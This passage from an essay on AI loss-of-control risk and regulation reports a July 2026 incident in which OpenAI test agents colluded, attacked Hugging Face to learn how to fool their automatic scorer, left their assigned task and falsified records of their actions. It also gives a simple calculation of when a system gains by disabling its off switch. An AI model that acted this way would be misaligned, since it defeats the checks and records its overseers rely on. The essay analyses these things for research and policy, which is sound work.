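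A more basic objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity. Talk of AI becoming "smarter than us" suggests that mice, people and superintelligence can be ranked on one scale, but *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about what intelligence and generality are. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue in *How AI Fails Us* that the AI industry wrongly treats intelligence as autonomous when it is social and relational. Building an airliner, for example, takes many people, and no single employee could do it alone.

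The argument does not depend on ranking intelligence on a single scale. To gain power over people, a system would need to be good enough at certain things, such as planning, persuasion and hacking, but could be hopeless at others. An uneven system might therefore become dangerous well before it exceeded people across most domains, though people could also exploit its weaknesses. AI agents can cooperate too, as more than a thousand of them did in July 2026, so the social character of intelligence does not put it out of machines' reach.

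Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended ones, such as deciding which research is worth doing. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This matters for timing because many forecasts of very fast progress assume that AI will soon automate AI research. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute their argument about open-ended tasks, since a proof can be checked. But these were the first results of a series that they plan to repeat with better models, and a system could be dangerous at hacking, where success is also easy to check, without being a good scientist.

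Commentators also disagree about which evidence to trust. Hanania, who thinks AI is a normal technology, trusts market prices more than warnings from people in the industry. He writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that graphs of rising AI abilities can mislead. Investors have money at stake, but share prices are a poor guide to the risk of human extinction because nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen.

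### Whether capability brings power

People control what happens to gorillas, although gorillas are much stronger. People gained that control through their ability to plan, make tools and cooperate, and an AI system that was much better at these things might gain similar control over us.

Among people, however, the most intelligent are rarely in charge, because power comes from offices, armies, money and the trust of others. The usual reply is that people differ little in intelligence compared with the gap between them and a superintelligent AI, and that such an AI could make a thousand copies of itself, which no person can do. Another weakness of the comparison with gorillas is that humans design AI systems and own the data centres they run on, while gorillas never had that kind of control over humans.

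Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable the models are. AI might discover drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would be powerful enough to overcome such obstacles.

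This is a good objection to forecasts that AI will cure most diseases within a few years, because new drugs need a regulator's approval. It is weaker against loss of control, because approval rules don't delay a system that acts without permission, for example by stealing a password. Competition may also lead people to remove the obstacles themselves, since a firm that lets AI approve its payments can move faster than one that waits for a manager.

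Physical limits are harder to evade. An AI system needs chips and electricity, and for now it needs people to produce them and repair the equipment. A system that got rid of people in 2026 would soon stop running. This dependence gives the world some protection until robots can run power stations and chip factories, but a system could still gain power by working through people, as most human rulers do.

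### The view that AI remains a tool

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without developing goals of their own. In their view, a harmful AI system is like a badly designed machine, and the people who built it or gave it too much access are responsible.

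The view that AI is a tool fits a chatbot that answers one question and stops, but it fits less well when a company gives an agent a goal and leaves it to choose its own steps for days. The agent may still be a tool in the legal sense, since somebody built it and switched it on. But nobody directs each step, and the worry is about the steps that nobody foresaw.

People can withhold autonomy from an AI agent by limiting what it can access and requiring a human to approve its important actions. These measures would remove much of the risk if everyone adopted them, but competition gives each company a reason not to, and even a careful company's limits may fail.

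### Why different aims favour the same means

In a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom argued that a machine could seek power even if no one built in a desire for it, contrary to a common objection. His argument rests on *instrumental goals*, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any other goal. A system built to prove theorems and one built to raise a company's profits could both do more with extra computing power, money and information, and neither could do anything once switched off. Both could therefore seek resources and continued operation, even though their aims have nothing to do with either.

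Simple algebra shows when a system does better by avoiding shutdown. Suppose finishing a task is worth V to the system, and there is a probability p that its operators will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect (1 − p)V. If it disables the switch, and doing so uses up c in value, it can expect V − c. Disabling the switch is the better option whenever pV is greater than c. This holds whether V measures theorems or profits, and it doesn't assume that the system fears death.

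The same inequality shows how the incentive could disappear. A system with a short task has little to gain, because its operators are unlikely to interrupt it. Good monitoring raises c, since a system that tampers with the switch may be caught and lose everything. Developers could also train a system to treat obstructing its operators as very bad in itself, though this requires them to be able to give a system the aims they intend. So the theory establishes that many aims give a system reason to seek power unless something in the system or its surroundings weighs against it, not that every capable system will do so.

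### Whether developers can choose a system's aims

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Training rewards behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different aims. A model that tries to help people and a model that tries to please its raters will give the same answers as long as the raters recognise real help. Their answers will differ once a flattering falsehood scores better than the truth, but a developer who has seen only the earlier answers can't tell which model is which.

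One way to check is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August 2026 that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. *Motive* here means whatever in the model explains its behaviour, which needn't involve feelings.

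One counterargument is that millions of people already use AI models that mostly do what they ask. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to correct a model that misbehaves, and they have often done so. This is evidence about how AI behaves in ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence about a system that could escape correction, because no developer has been able to observe one.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, have since argued that even a fully aligned system, one whose behaviour matches human intentions, could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For example, a minister whose adviser is always right, but whose reasons she can never follow, still signs the papers but no longer makes the decisions. If Altman and Brockman are right,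 giving a superintelligence the right aims would make it much safer but would not by itself keep people in control of it.

### The break-out of July 2026

The best-documented evidence on aims and control comes from the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers about a week in July.

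OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, and meant to keep each agent isolated. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found a way to communicate with one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task. The attack was unnecessary even for their own purpose, because the agents had already found a way to cheat but wrongly believed that the scorer would detect it.

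This is close to what we would expect from the theory of instrumental goals. An aim as modest as passing a test led agents to seek information, allies and access to other people's computers. Some agents also deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, which fits the theory because it makes sense if continued operation is valuable only as a means.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR assessed contained some falsified material, all of it small in scale. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since most of this effort was directed at the automatic scorer. That distinction may not reassure a developer who relies on those records.

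The investigators had too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential information from the report, though METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions. The inquiry did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks. So current systems sometimes work together to pursue a score in ways their developers did not want. However, METR's findings do not show a lasting plan to take power, and most of the activity ended when the agents' runs did. The test also encouraged misbehavior by asking agents to hack and giving some of them no honest way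 to succeed.

More capable systems could behave better or worse. Developers may learn to train away the habit of cheating, in which case the incident will look like an early failure that was alarming but instructive. They may also train away only the cheating they can see. A more capable agent might have realised that it didn't need to attack Hugging Face, or it might have attacked without leaving 70,000 messages behind. METR wants companies to investigate which motives drive such incidents and how training produced them, which would help show which outcome is more likely.

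### What developers say about their own systems

Developers' own assessments differ. In August 2026 OpenAI said the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Altman said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

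Anthropic had just published a 186-page risk report. The company argued that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The two companies may have had different models and safeguards. But Anthropic's condition matters because a safeguard that stops a model from acting on a bad aim doesn't remove the aim, and a stronger model will test the safeguard harder.

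In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out a more demanding standard, the *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases. OpenAI called them an aspiration and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because new complexities emerge at each level of capability.

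Companies have an interest in these statements because admitting danger can make a product sound powerful, while denying it can reassure investors. OpenAI's admission is still fairly credible, since it came with a delay to the company's own work.

### Whether a failure could be undone

People recover from most technological failures, for example by grounding an aircraft, recalling a drug or restoring files from a backup. Loss of control over an AI might be different because the AI could resist attempts to correct it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) limits the term "loss of control" to cases with "no clear path to regaining control". A system that had copied itself to computers in many countries, or that ran essential services, would be hard to switch off even if everyone agreed to do so.

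Optimists expect smaller failures to come first and prompt people to act. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* thought such warnings would lead governments to impose protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. The July attack partly supports them, since it became public and OpenAI delayed some of its training the following month.

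But warnings come from systems that are weak or careless enough to be caught. If later systems were better at hiding what they do, the warnings could stop while the danger grew, and people might think the problem had been solved. A warning is also useful only if there is time to act on it. The premise that losing control would be irreversible is therefore the hardest to test, because only the disaster itself could test it conclusively.

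### How far experts disagree

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects well-known figures' estimates of the risk of "doom" from AI. Roman Yampolskiy, who told a British parliamentary committee that his concern was eleven out of ten, puts it at 99.9%, the safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46% and Yoshua Bengio at 20%. Many of those listed don't specify a period, and they don't all mean the same event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

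Surveys define the outcome more carefully, though each defines a different one.

| Survey | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | AI with unintended aims causes a catastrophe by 2030 | Mean about 17%, or 9% with practical safeguards |
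| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

The 2023 figures come from 1,321 researchers, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports them with the exact question. Half of the researchers answered 5% or less, but enough gave high answers to raise the mean to more than three times the median. The results also depend on who is asked. People who had chosen to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the question.

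In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts over several rounds, in which the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Their definition of a catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable harm to things such as democracy. The 9% figure for a catastrophe by 2030 is therefore less alarming than it sounds, because a software failure that caused losses above $100 billion but killed no one would count.

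The Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios come closest to testing the argument. In the "rapid" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Respondents had to assume that the argument's premises about ability and timing were true, but the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at only 10%. In the slow scenario, where AI assists human workers, the median was 2%. So most of these experts agree that more capable AI is more dangerous, but think people would probably avoid a catastrophe. However, the question defines a catastrophe by deaths, so it includes attacks by terrorists using an obedient AI and excludes a loss of control in which nobody dies.

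The two panels seem to disagree about smaller disasters too. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031 from any AI cause. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a chance of about 17% by 2030 from unintended aims alone, even though their threshold for deaths was far higher. Part of the difference comes from comparing a median with a mean, and part from the harms to democracy that only Saeri and colleagues count.

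Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers said their greatest worry was out-of-control AI threatening human existence. This doesn't show that researchers think the risk is negligible, because they can take it seriously and still worry more about something nearer, just as the voters who expected extinction still ranked other issues higher. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

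Expertise may not help much. Nobody has a record of correct predictions about AI that surpasses human intelligence, so nobody can check which experts to trust. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that estimates from superforecasters, people with a proven record on shorter-term questions, have differed from those of specialists by about a factor of ten. Its main experiment put the 2023 question to 241 AI models, and almost all of them gave loss of control as the most likely cause of disaster. The models learned from what people have written about AI, so their agreement adds no independent evidence.

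### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The published version lists 1,171 signatories, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They warn of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", because companies may be close to automating AI research. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development.

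The letter is more specific than the 2023 statement on extinction because it describes a way control might fail. But as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* observes, the signatories don't ask anyone to stop or pause. They want the world to be able to slow AI development, which a person can want without expecting disaster. Zvi strongly supports the letter and, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises its wording for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. He also concludes that many of the signatories are "terrified", but the same wording makes that hard to know.

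Like the legislators who signed ControlAI's statement, the letter's signatories had different reasons for signing, as their personal comments show. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, writes that the letter helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Christian Ryan of Anthropic is concerned with the liberty and prosperity of the free world.

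The letter and the resignations are good evidence that many people who know the technology well are sincerely worried, though the letter doesn't show what share of employees agree. Critics have long dismissed the industry's warnings as marketing, or as a bid for regulation that suits the largest firms, as Ghaffary recalls in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. That might explain why an executive would sign, but it is a poor explanation for why Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and accused the company and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". In the same week, when Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit arm, he said he did not think the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

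### Misuse, and handing over decisions

The fear of losing control of AI is often confused with the fear that people will misuse it. When a person uses AI to make a virus or break into a bank, the AI may be doing exactly what its user wants. Misuse therefore doesn't require AI to have unintended aims or to exceed people across most domains. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about the two risks separately. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for AI with unintended aims. The security practitioners described earlier also ranked misuse well above a gradual loss of human agency.

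Better methods for making AI obey would reduce the risk that it escapes human control, but they would also give a would-be dictator more dependable AI soldiers and censors. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study estimated an 18% chance that the concentration of power and wealth among AI's owners would lead to catastrophe by 2030.

People could also lose control without any attack, by handing decisions to machines one at a time. A bank might let AI decide on loans because it makes fewer mistakes. Its competitors follow, then ministries and courts, and after some years nobody remembers how to do the work or dares to overrule the system. Each step may be reasonable, and the AI may never disobey. Saeri and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that this could still be dangerous, because ordinary people have some power today through the need of economies and states for their work, thinking and consent.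 If AI supplied all three, strikes and votes could lose their force.

This fear depends only on AI being good enough that people keep choosing it, not on hostile aims or superintelligence. It shares the premise about irreversibility, since a society that has forgotten how to run its power grid cannot easily take it back. Wang expressed a similar concern when he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. It is harder to say when a handover has gone too far. People already let software fly aircraft and price insurance, mostly with good results, and a patient who follows her doctor's advice has not lost control of her life, because she can still ask for a second opinion. One test of a handover is whether people could still get a second opinion from somebody else.

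## The argument from danger to regulation

A chance that people will lose control of AI does not by itself show that governments should pass laws about it, because governments leave many risks alone and a bad law can increase a danger. To complete the argument, campaigners often point out how many people are afraid. That fear can serve as evidence that a danger exists or as a democratic reason for government to act. It can also explain why legislators acted without showing that they were right.

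### Fear as evidence, mandate and motive

Public fear is evidence of danger only if people would be less afraid of a safe technology. Films, headlines and distrust of technology companies would probably frighten many people whether or not AI is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a 5% chance that AI is gravely dangerous, a 90% chance that most people would be worried if it is, and a 75% chance that they would be if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, learning that most people are worried should raise her estimate of the danger from 5% to only about 5.9%. The public has also sometimes misjudged danger. Many parents feared the MMR vaccine, which was safe, and generations of smokers hardly feared cigarettes. The worries of AI researchers are better evidence, because some of them have watched the systems misbehave.

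Public fear can still be a reason for a democracy to regulate. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, argued that social pressures lead people to dwell on some dangers and neglect others. He wanted experts shielded from politics to set rules by comparing costs and benefits. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that public fears express people's values as well as their factual beliefs, so experts who overrule a fear may also overrule a view of what a good society is. For example, a voter may not want machines to run the courts even if they would make fewer mistakes than judges. About eight in ten Americans want their government to keep AI under human control, which gives the government some reason to try even if the danger is smaller than they think.

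But a mandate of this kind doesn't determine which rule to adopt or make a useless rule work. It is also weaker where the fear rests on a factual mistake, since other people would lose something because of the mistake. Kahan and colleagues also concede to Sunstein that expert analysis may protect the law from divisive contests over whose values the state endorses.

A motive can explain why a law passed without justifying the law. In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, set in Chicago's meatpacking plants, disgusted so many readers that it helped push a meat inspection law through Congress. Their disgust explains why Congress acted that year, but the state of the meat justified the law. Similarly, whether an AI law is good doesn't depend on whether the legislators who vote for it sincerely dread superintelligence or only want to keep their seats.

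### Four premises

A case for regulation that doesn't depend on how frightened people are needs four premises:

1. There is a non-negligible chance that AI will cause grave harm.
2. Competing developers bear only part of the cost of that harm.
3. Rules can lower the chance.
4. The cost of the rules is acceptable.

Either loss of control or misuse of an obedient AI could support the first premise, so the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. The second premise explains why governments can't leave the matter to developers, even though developers also want to avoid disasters.

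An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an activity to people who had no part in deciding on it. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that market incentives will probably lead the developers of the most capable models to spend too little on safety, partly because a disaster could cost more than a developer could pay in compensation. Suppose that releasing a model would be worth $10 billion to its developer and $40 billion to its users, but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10 million people. Valuing each life at $10 million, a figure American agencies use, the expected harm is $100 billion, twice the total benefit. But the developer can't lose more than it owns. If it owns $500 billion, its expected loss is only $500 million, so releasing the model would still look profitable to the developer.

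The risk of extinction may not restrain developers, even though they would die too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AGI mathematically. In the model, a catastrophe harms every competitor equally, whoever causes it. Each competitor faces the same risk whether it moves first or later, so the risk cancels out when it compares the two payoffs. Making the catastrophe larger therefore doesn't slow the race. This result depends on competitors believing that they would face the danger anyway. A developer that thought its own restraint would stop the race would have a strong reason to hold back.

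Careful developers also lose time. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a careful developer pays an extra cost and needs W rounds of work to win the race, while one that cuts corners needs only W/s, where s is greater than 1. If W is 30 and s is 1.5, the careless developer finishes in 20 rounds. But it also risks a disaster of its own, so cutting corners isn't always the winning strategy.

A later review of such models, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), found that rules help only under some conditions. In some races, developers choose safety without being forced to. In others, speed is better for society despite the risk, and penalties only reduce useful innovation. Rules are needed in races where safety would be better for everyone but careless developers gain a competitive advantage. Penalising only developers who broke a promise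 to be safe worked well in the models, because it did not reduce useful innovation. Nobody knows which of these the real race resembles, and the answer could change as AI becomes more capable.

Externalities can also be positive. Inventors usually capture only a small part of the value of their inventions, so a company may have too little reason to develop a medical AI that would save thousands of strangers. The second premise therefore supports rules aimed at dangerous work better than it supports slowing all AI work.

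The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues gives some support to the third premise. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks they considered if the world carried on as usual, but for only five with practical safeguards. These are forecasts by people who often work on such safeguards, and laws are only one way to bring safeguards about. One of the experts suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company and police one another through it, but this would work only if the reckless developers joined.

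### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

The *precautionary principle* is the view that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against a serious or irreversible harm. A well-known version is in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which states should not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental damage. This version is quite modest, because a government can still refuse to act if the measure would cost too much.

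Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution is now a general principle of international law, and that it covers AI as well as the environment. They argue that this principle and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI to guard against human extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. They also accept that nobody knows how likely extinction is, but think a risk above zero is enough to require regulation when the possible harm is so large.

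"Above zero" is too low a bar. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who is himself deeply worried about AI, points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. Sunstein goes further and calls a principle that forbids risky steps incoherent. Precautions create dangers of their own, so the principle forbids both acting and not acting. A pause in AI development, for instance, might delay a cure for cancer.

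Defenders of precaution can reply that extinction is permanent, whereas a government can end a delay at any time. That difference matters for humanity as a whole, but not for a patient who dies waiting for the cure. The Rio version escapes Sunstein's charge because "cost-effective" requires governments to compare the dangers on both sides. But it then settles very little by itself, because the decision depends mostly on how that comparison turns out.

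What the principle permits also depends on how many decisions a government considers at once. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh observes that a single slightly better model adds very little to the chance of catastrophe and may do much good, so the principle permits it. But the principle may forbid a whole series of such models.

Häggström illustrates the point with a limit set by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development ends in extinction, and calls this his "Faust parameter". If regulators allowed a 2% risk for every new model, and the risks were independent, the chance of extinction would pass 50% at the 35th release, since 0.98 to the power of 35 is about 0.49. To keep the total at 2% over 50 releases, they would have to limit each one to about 0.04%. Real releases aren't independent, because people learn something about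 the next model from each one that turns out to be safe, but a government that assesses models one at a time still needs to keep a running total of the risk.

### The argument from consent

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who proposes to jump a gap in an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, but AI companies, Häggström argues, expose eight billion people to a risk without asking them.

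In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. Häggström recognises that this rule can't be applied unchanged to technology. If everyone had a veto, one objector could stop any large project, ending the progress that made the world rich, but anyone without a veto would be affected without their consent. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI is a central issue and voters understand it. American voters came closer to this in November 2026 than ever before, although many were thinking about data centres. They also can't consent on behalf of people in Nigeria or Japan.

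The argument from consent supports public control over the decision, but not necessarily caution, because well-informed voters might decide to take the risk. A pause also imposes a danger on people who never agreed to it, since no one consented to the diseases that AI might cure.

### A hypothetical rule, worked through

In the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery. A patient who declines surgery still has the disease, while declining to play Russian roulette leaves a person unharmed. Which comparison fits better therefore depends on how much the world loses by waiting.

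Suppose a rule would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone from 2% to 1.5%, but would delay AI's benefits by a year (these figures are invented). The rule is worth adopting if reducing the risk by half a percentage point matters more than getting the benefits a year sooner.

The rule is worth more in money than it costs, unless AI's benefits are enormous. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, as American agencies do, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. Avoiding half a percentage point of risk is then worth $50,000. Average output per person in the United States is about $85,000 a year, so if AI would raise incomes by a tenth, a year's delay costs about $8,500 a person, well below the $50,000 benefit.

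Medical benefits make the decision much closer. According to Bostrom, 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Cutting the risk by half a percentage point saves, on average, 40 million of the world's eight billion people. If AI could prevent every death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lead to more deaths than the rule prevented. The two numbers would be equal if AI could prevent a little under two-thirds of deaths.

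| What counts | Expected gain from lower risk | Cost of a year's delay | Verdict on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, if AI raises American incomes by a tenth | $50,000 a person | $8,500 a person | For |
| Living people, if AI prevents half of all deaths | 40 million lives | 31 million lives | For |
| Living people, if AI prevents all deaths | 40 million lives | 62 million lives | Against |
| Ten million billion future people as well | 50 trillion lives | 62 million lives | For |

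The fourth row uses Bostrom's estimate, cited by Häggström, of how many people might yet live on Earth. Anyone who gives those possible people full weight will favour almost any rule that reduces the risk of extinction.

Counting deaths also treats every death as an equal loss. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while a catastrophe would kill children too. This difference favours the rule unless AI could make the old young again. Bostrom assumes that it could, and that superintelligence could extend the average remaining life of people alive today from 40 years to 1,400. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

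Bostrom's model also exaggerates the harm of short delays. It treats 40 remaining years of life as a constant one-in-forty chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Even so, he often finds it best to pause for some months or a few years between building AGI and deploying it widely, because safety researchers could then study the real system. He might therefore favor a year's delay at that point but not earlier.

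In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the calculation as a general argument for acceleration. The reply was that the calculation covers only the interests of people now alive, as one part of a wider moral view, and does not settle what to do.

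Attitudes to risk matter too. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asked what one-time chance of extinction people should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year. The answer was 33% under one standard assumption about how much people who are already rich value extra wealth. It fell to 2% or less under more cautious assumptions, in which extra wealth is worth less to them. If AI also halved death rates, even cautious people would accept about 25%.

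All these calculations hold only if the rule works. If it instead drives development to a country with laxer rules, where the chance of catastrophe is 3%, it adds a percentage point of risk, or 80 million expected deaths, and may not delay anything. If q is the probability of such a move, the overall risk is 1.5% × (1 − q) + 3% × q, which equals the original 2% when q is one-third. Even someone who thinks the delay does no harm should therefore oppose this rule if the chance of driving development abroad is more than one in three.

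### Small probabilities of vast harm

Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction seems to justify a great deal if extinction is bad enough. Häggström calculates that an AI model with that chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average. He gives the figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge harms can lead to absurd conclusions. For example, a government could justify closing every university to prevent someone from having a dangerous idea, if the possible harm were large enough. The problem resembles Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of infinite reward outweighs every earthly consideration.

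Proponents of regulation can avoid most of this problem. Half of the AI researchers in the large 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more, far above one in a million. The argument also doesn't need trillions of future people. Jones leaves them out and still finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is usually worthwhile. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

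The objection still has force in those exceptions. A risk of 5% may be large, but one country's reporting rule might reduce it by only a millionth. Supporters then have to defend a tiny effect on a vast harm, which is the reasoning they hoped to avoid. It is also hard to know whether a rule has any effect. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty in estimates of AI catastrophe. Risk usually means that the odds are known, as in roulette, and uncertainty means that they are not. For the hypothetical rule, the fall from 2% to 1.5% was known. A real legislator would be comparing two guesses, and the difference between them could easily be smaller than the error in either.

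### China and other rivals

President Trump's main objection is that rules would let China overtake the United States. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" in the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), but he too wanted to keep the American lead. A columnist in BGR's *Brits want to ban ‘smarter-than-human’ AI* (2025) objects more broadly. He thinks a British ban would be futile if other countries went ahead, and that even countries that signed a worldwide ban would fund secret projects.

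One reply is that slowing AI in the United States would also slow it in China, as a scholar of international relations argues in The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). This is plausible to the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, but less so for advances they make on their own. The article also argues that unregulated AI threatens American security more than a Chinese surge in AI would, since hostile states already use American models for hacking and espionage.

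Whether it matters to build superintelligence before China depends on what the danger is. If nobody can control superintelligence, the first country to build it gains nothing, and building it a year before China only brings the disaster forward. A lead matters a great deal if the danger is that a hostile government will have a superintelligence that obeys it. Someone who fears both dangers has to decide which is more likely.

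The objection is also much weaker against some rules than others. Requiring companies to report accidents or protect their models from theft would hardly slow them, and better protection against theft would help preserve the American lead. The objection applies far more strongly to a long national pause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic therefore asked in September for common standards among democratic governments and for negotiations with countries such as China. An agreement with those countries would answer the objection only if each side could check that the other was complying.

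### Harms that are already here

Some critics say that talk of superintelligence distracts governments from the harm AI does now. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously, but argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that extreme positions about superintelligence weaken AI governance. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the effects of automated decisions, they want governments to hold the people behind AI systems accountable. TechTarget's *AI existential risk* lists bias, privacy risks and security breaches among the dangers that critics consider more likely.

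It is easier to argue for regulation from present harms, because legislators can hear evidence of them instead of having to estimate a probability. Matthew Raine, for example, told a Senate hearing that an AI chatbot had discouraged his son from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and had offered to write a suicide note.

A government can deal with both present and future harms from AI, and some measures help with both. Independent audits, accident reports and clear legal responsibility would make it easier to discover a chatbot that endangers children as well as an agent that escapes from a test. The two compete when legislative time is short. A parliament that uses its one AI bill of the year to ban superintelligence may not return to discrimination for several years. The choice should then depend on how likely and how severe the future harm is, and that harm shouldn't be dismissed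 as imaginary because it hasn't happened yet.

### Large firms and strong governments

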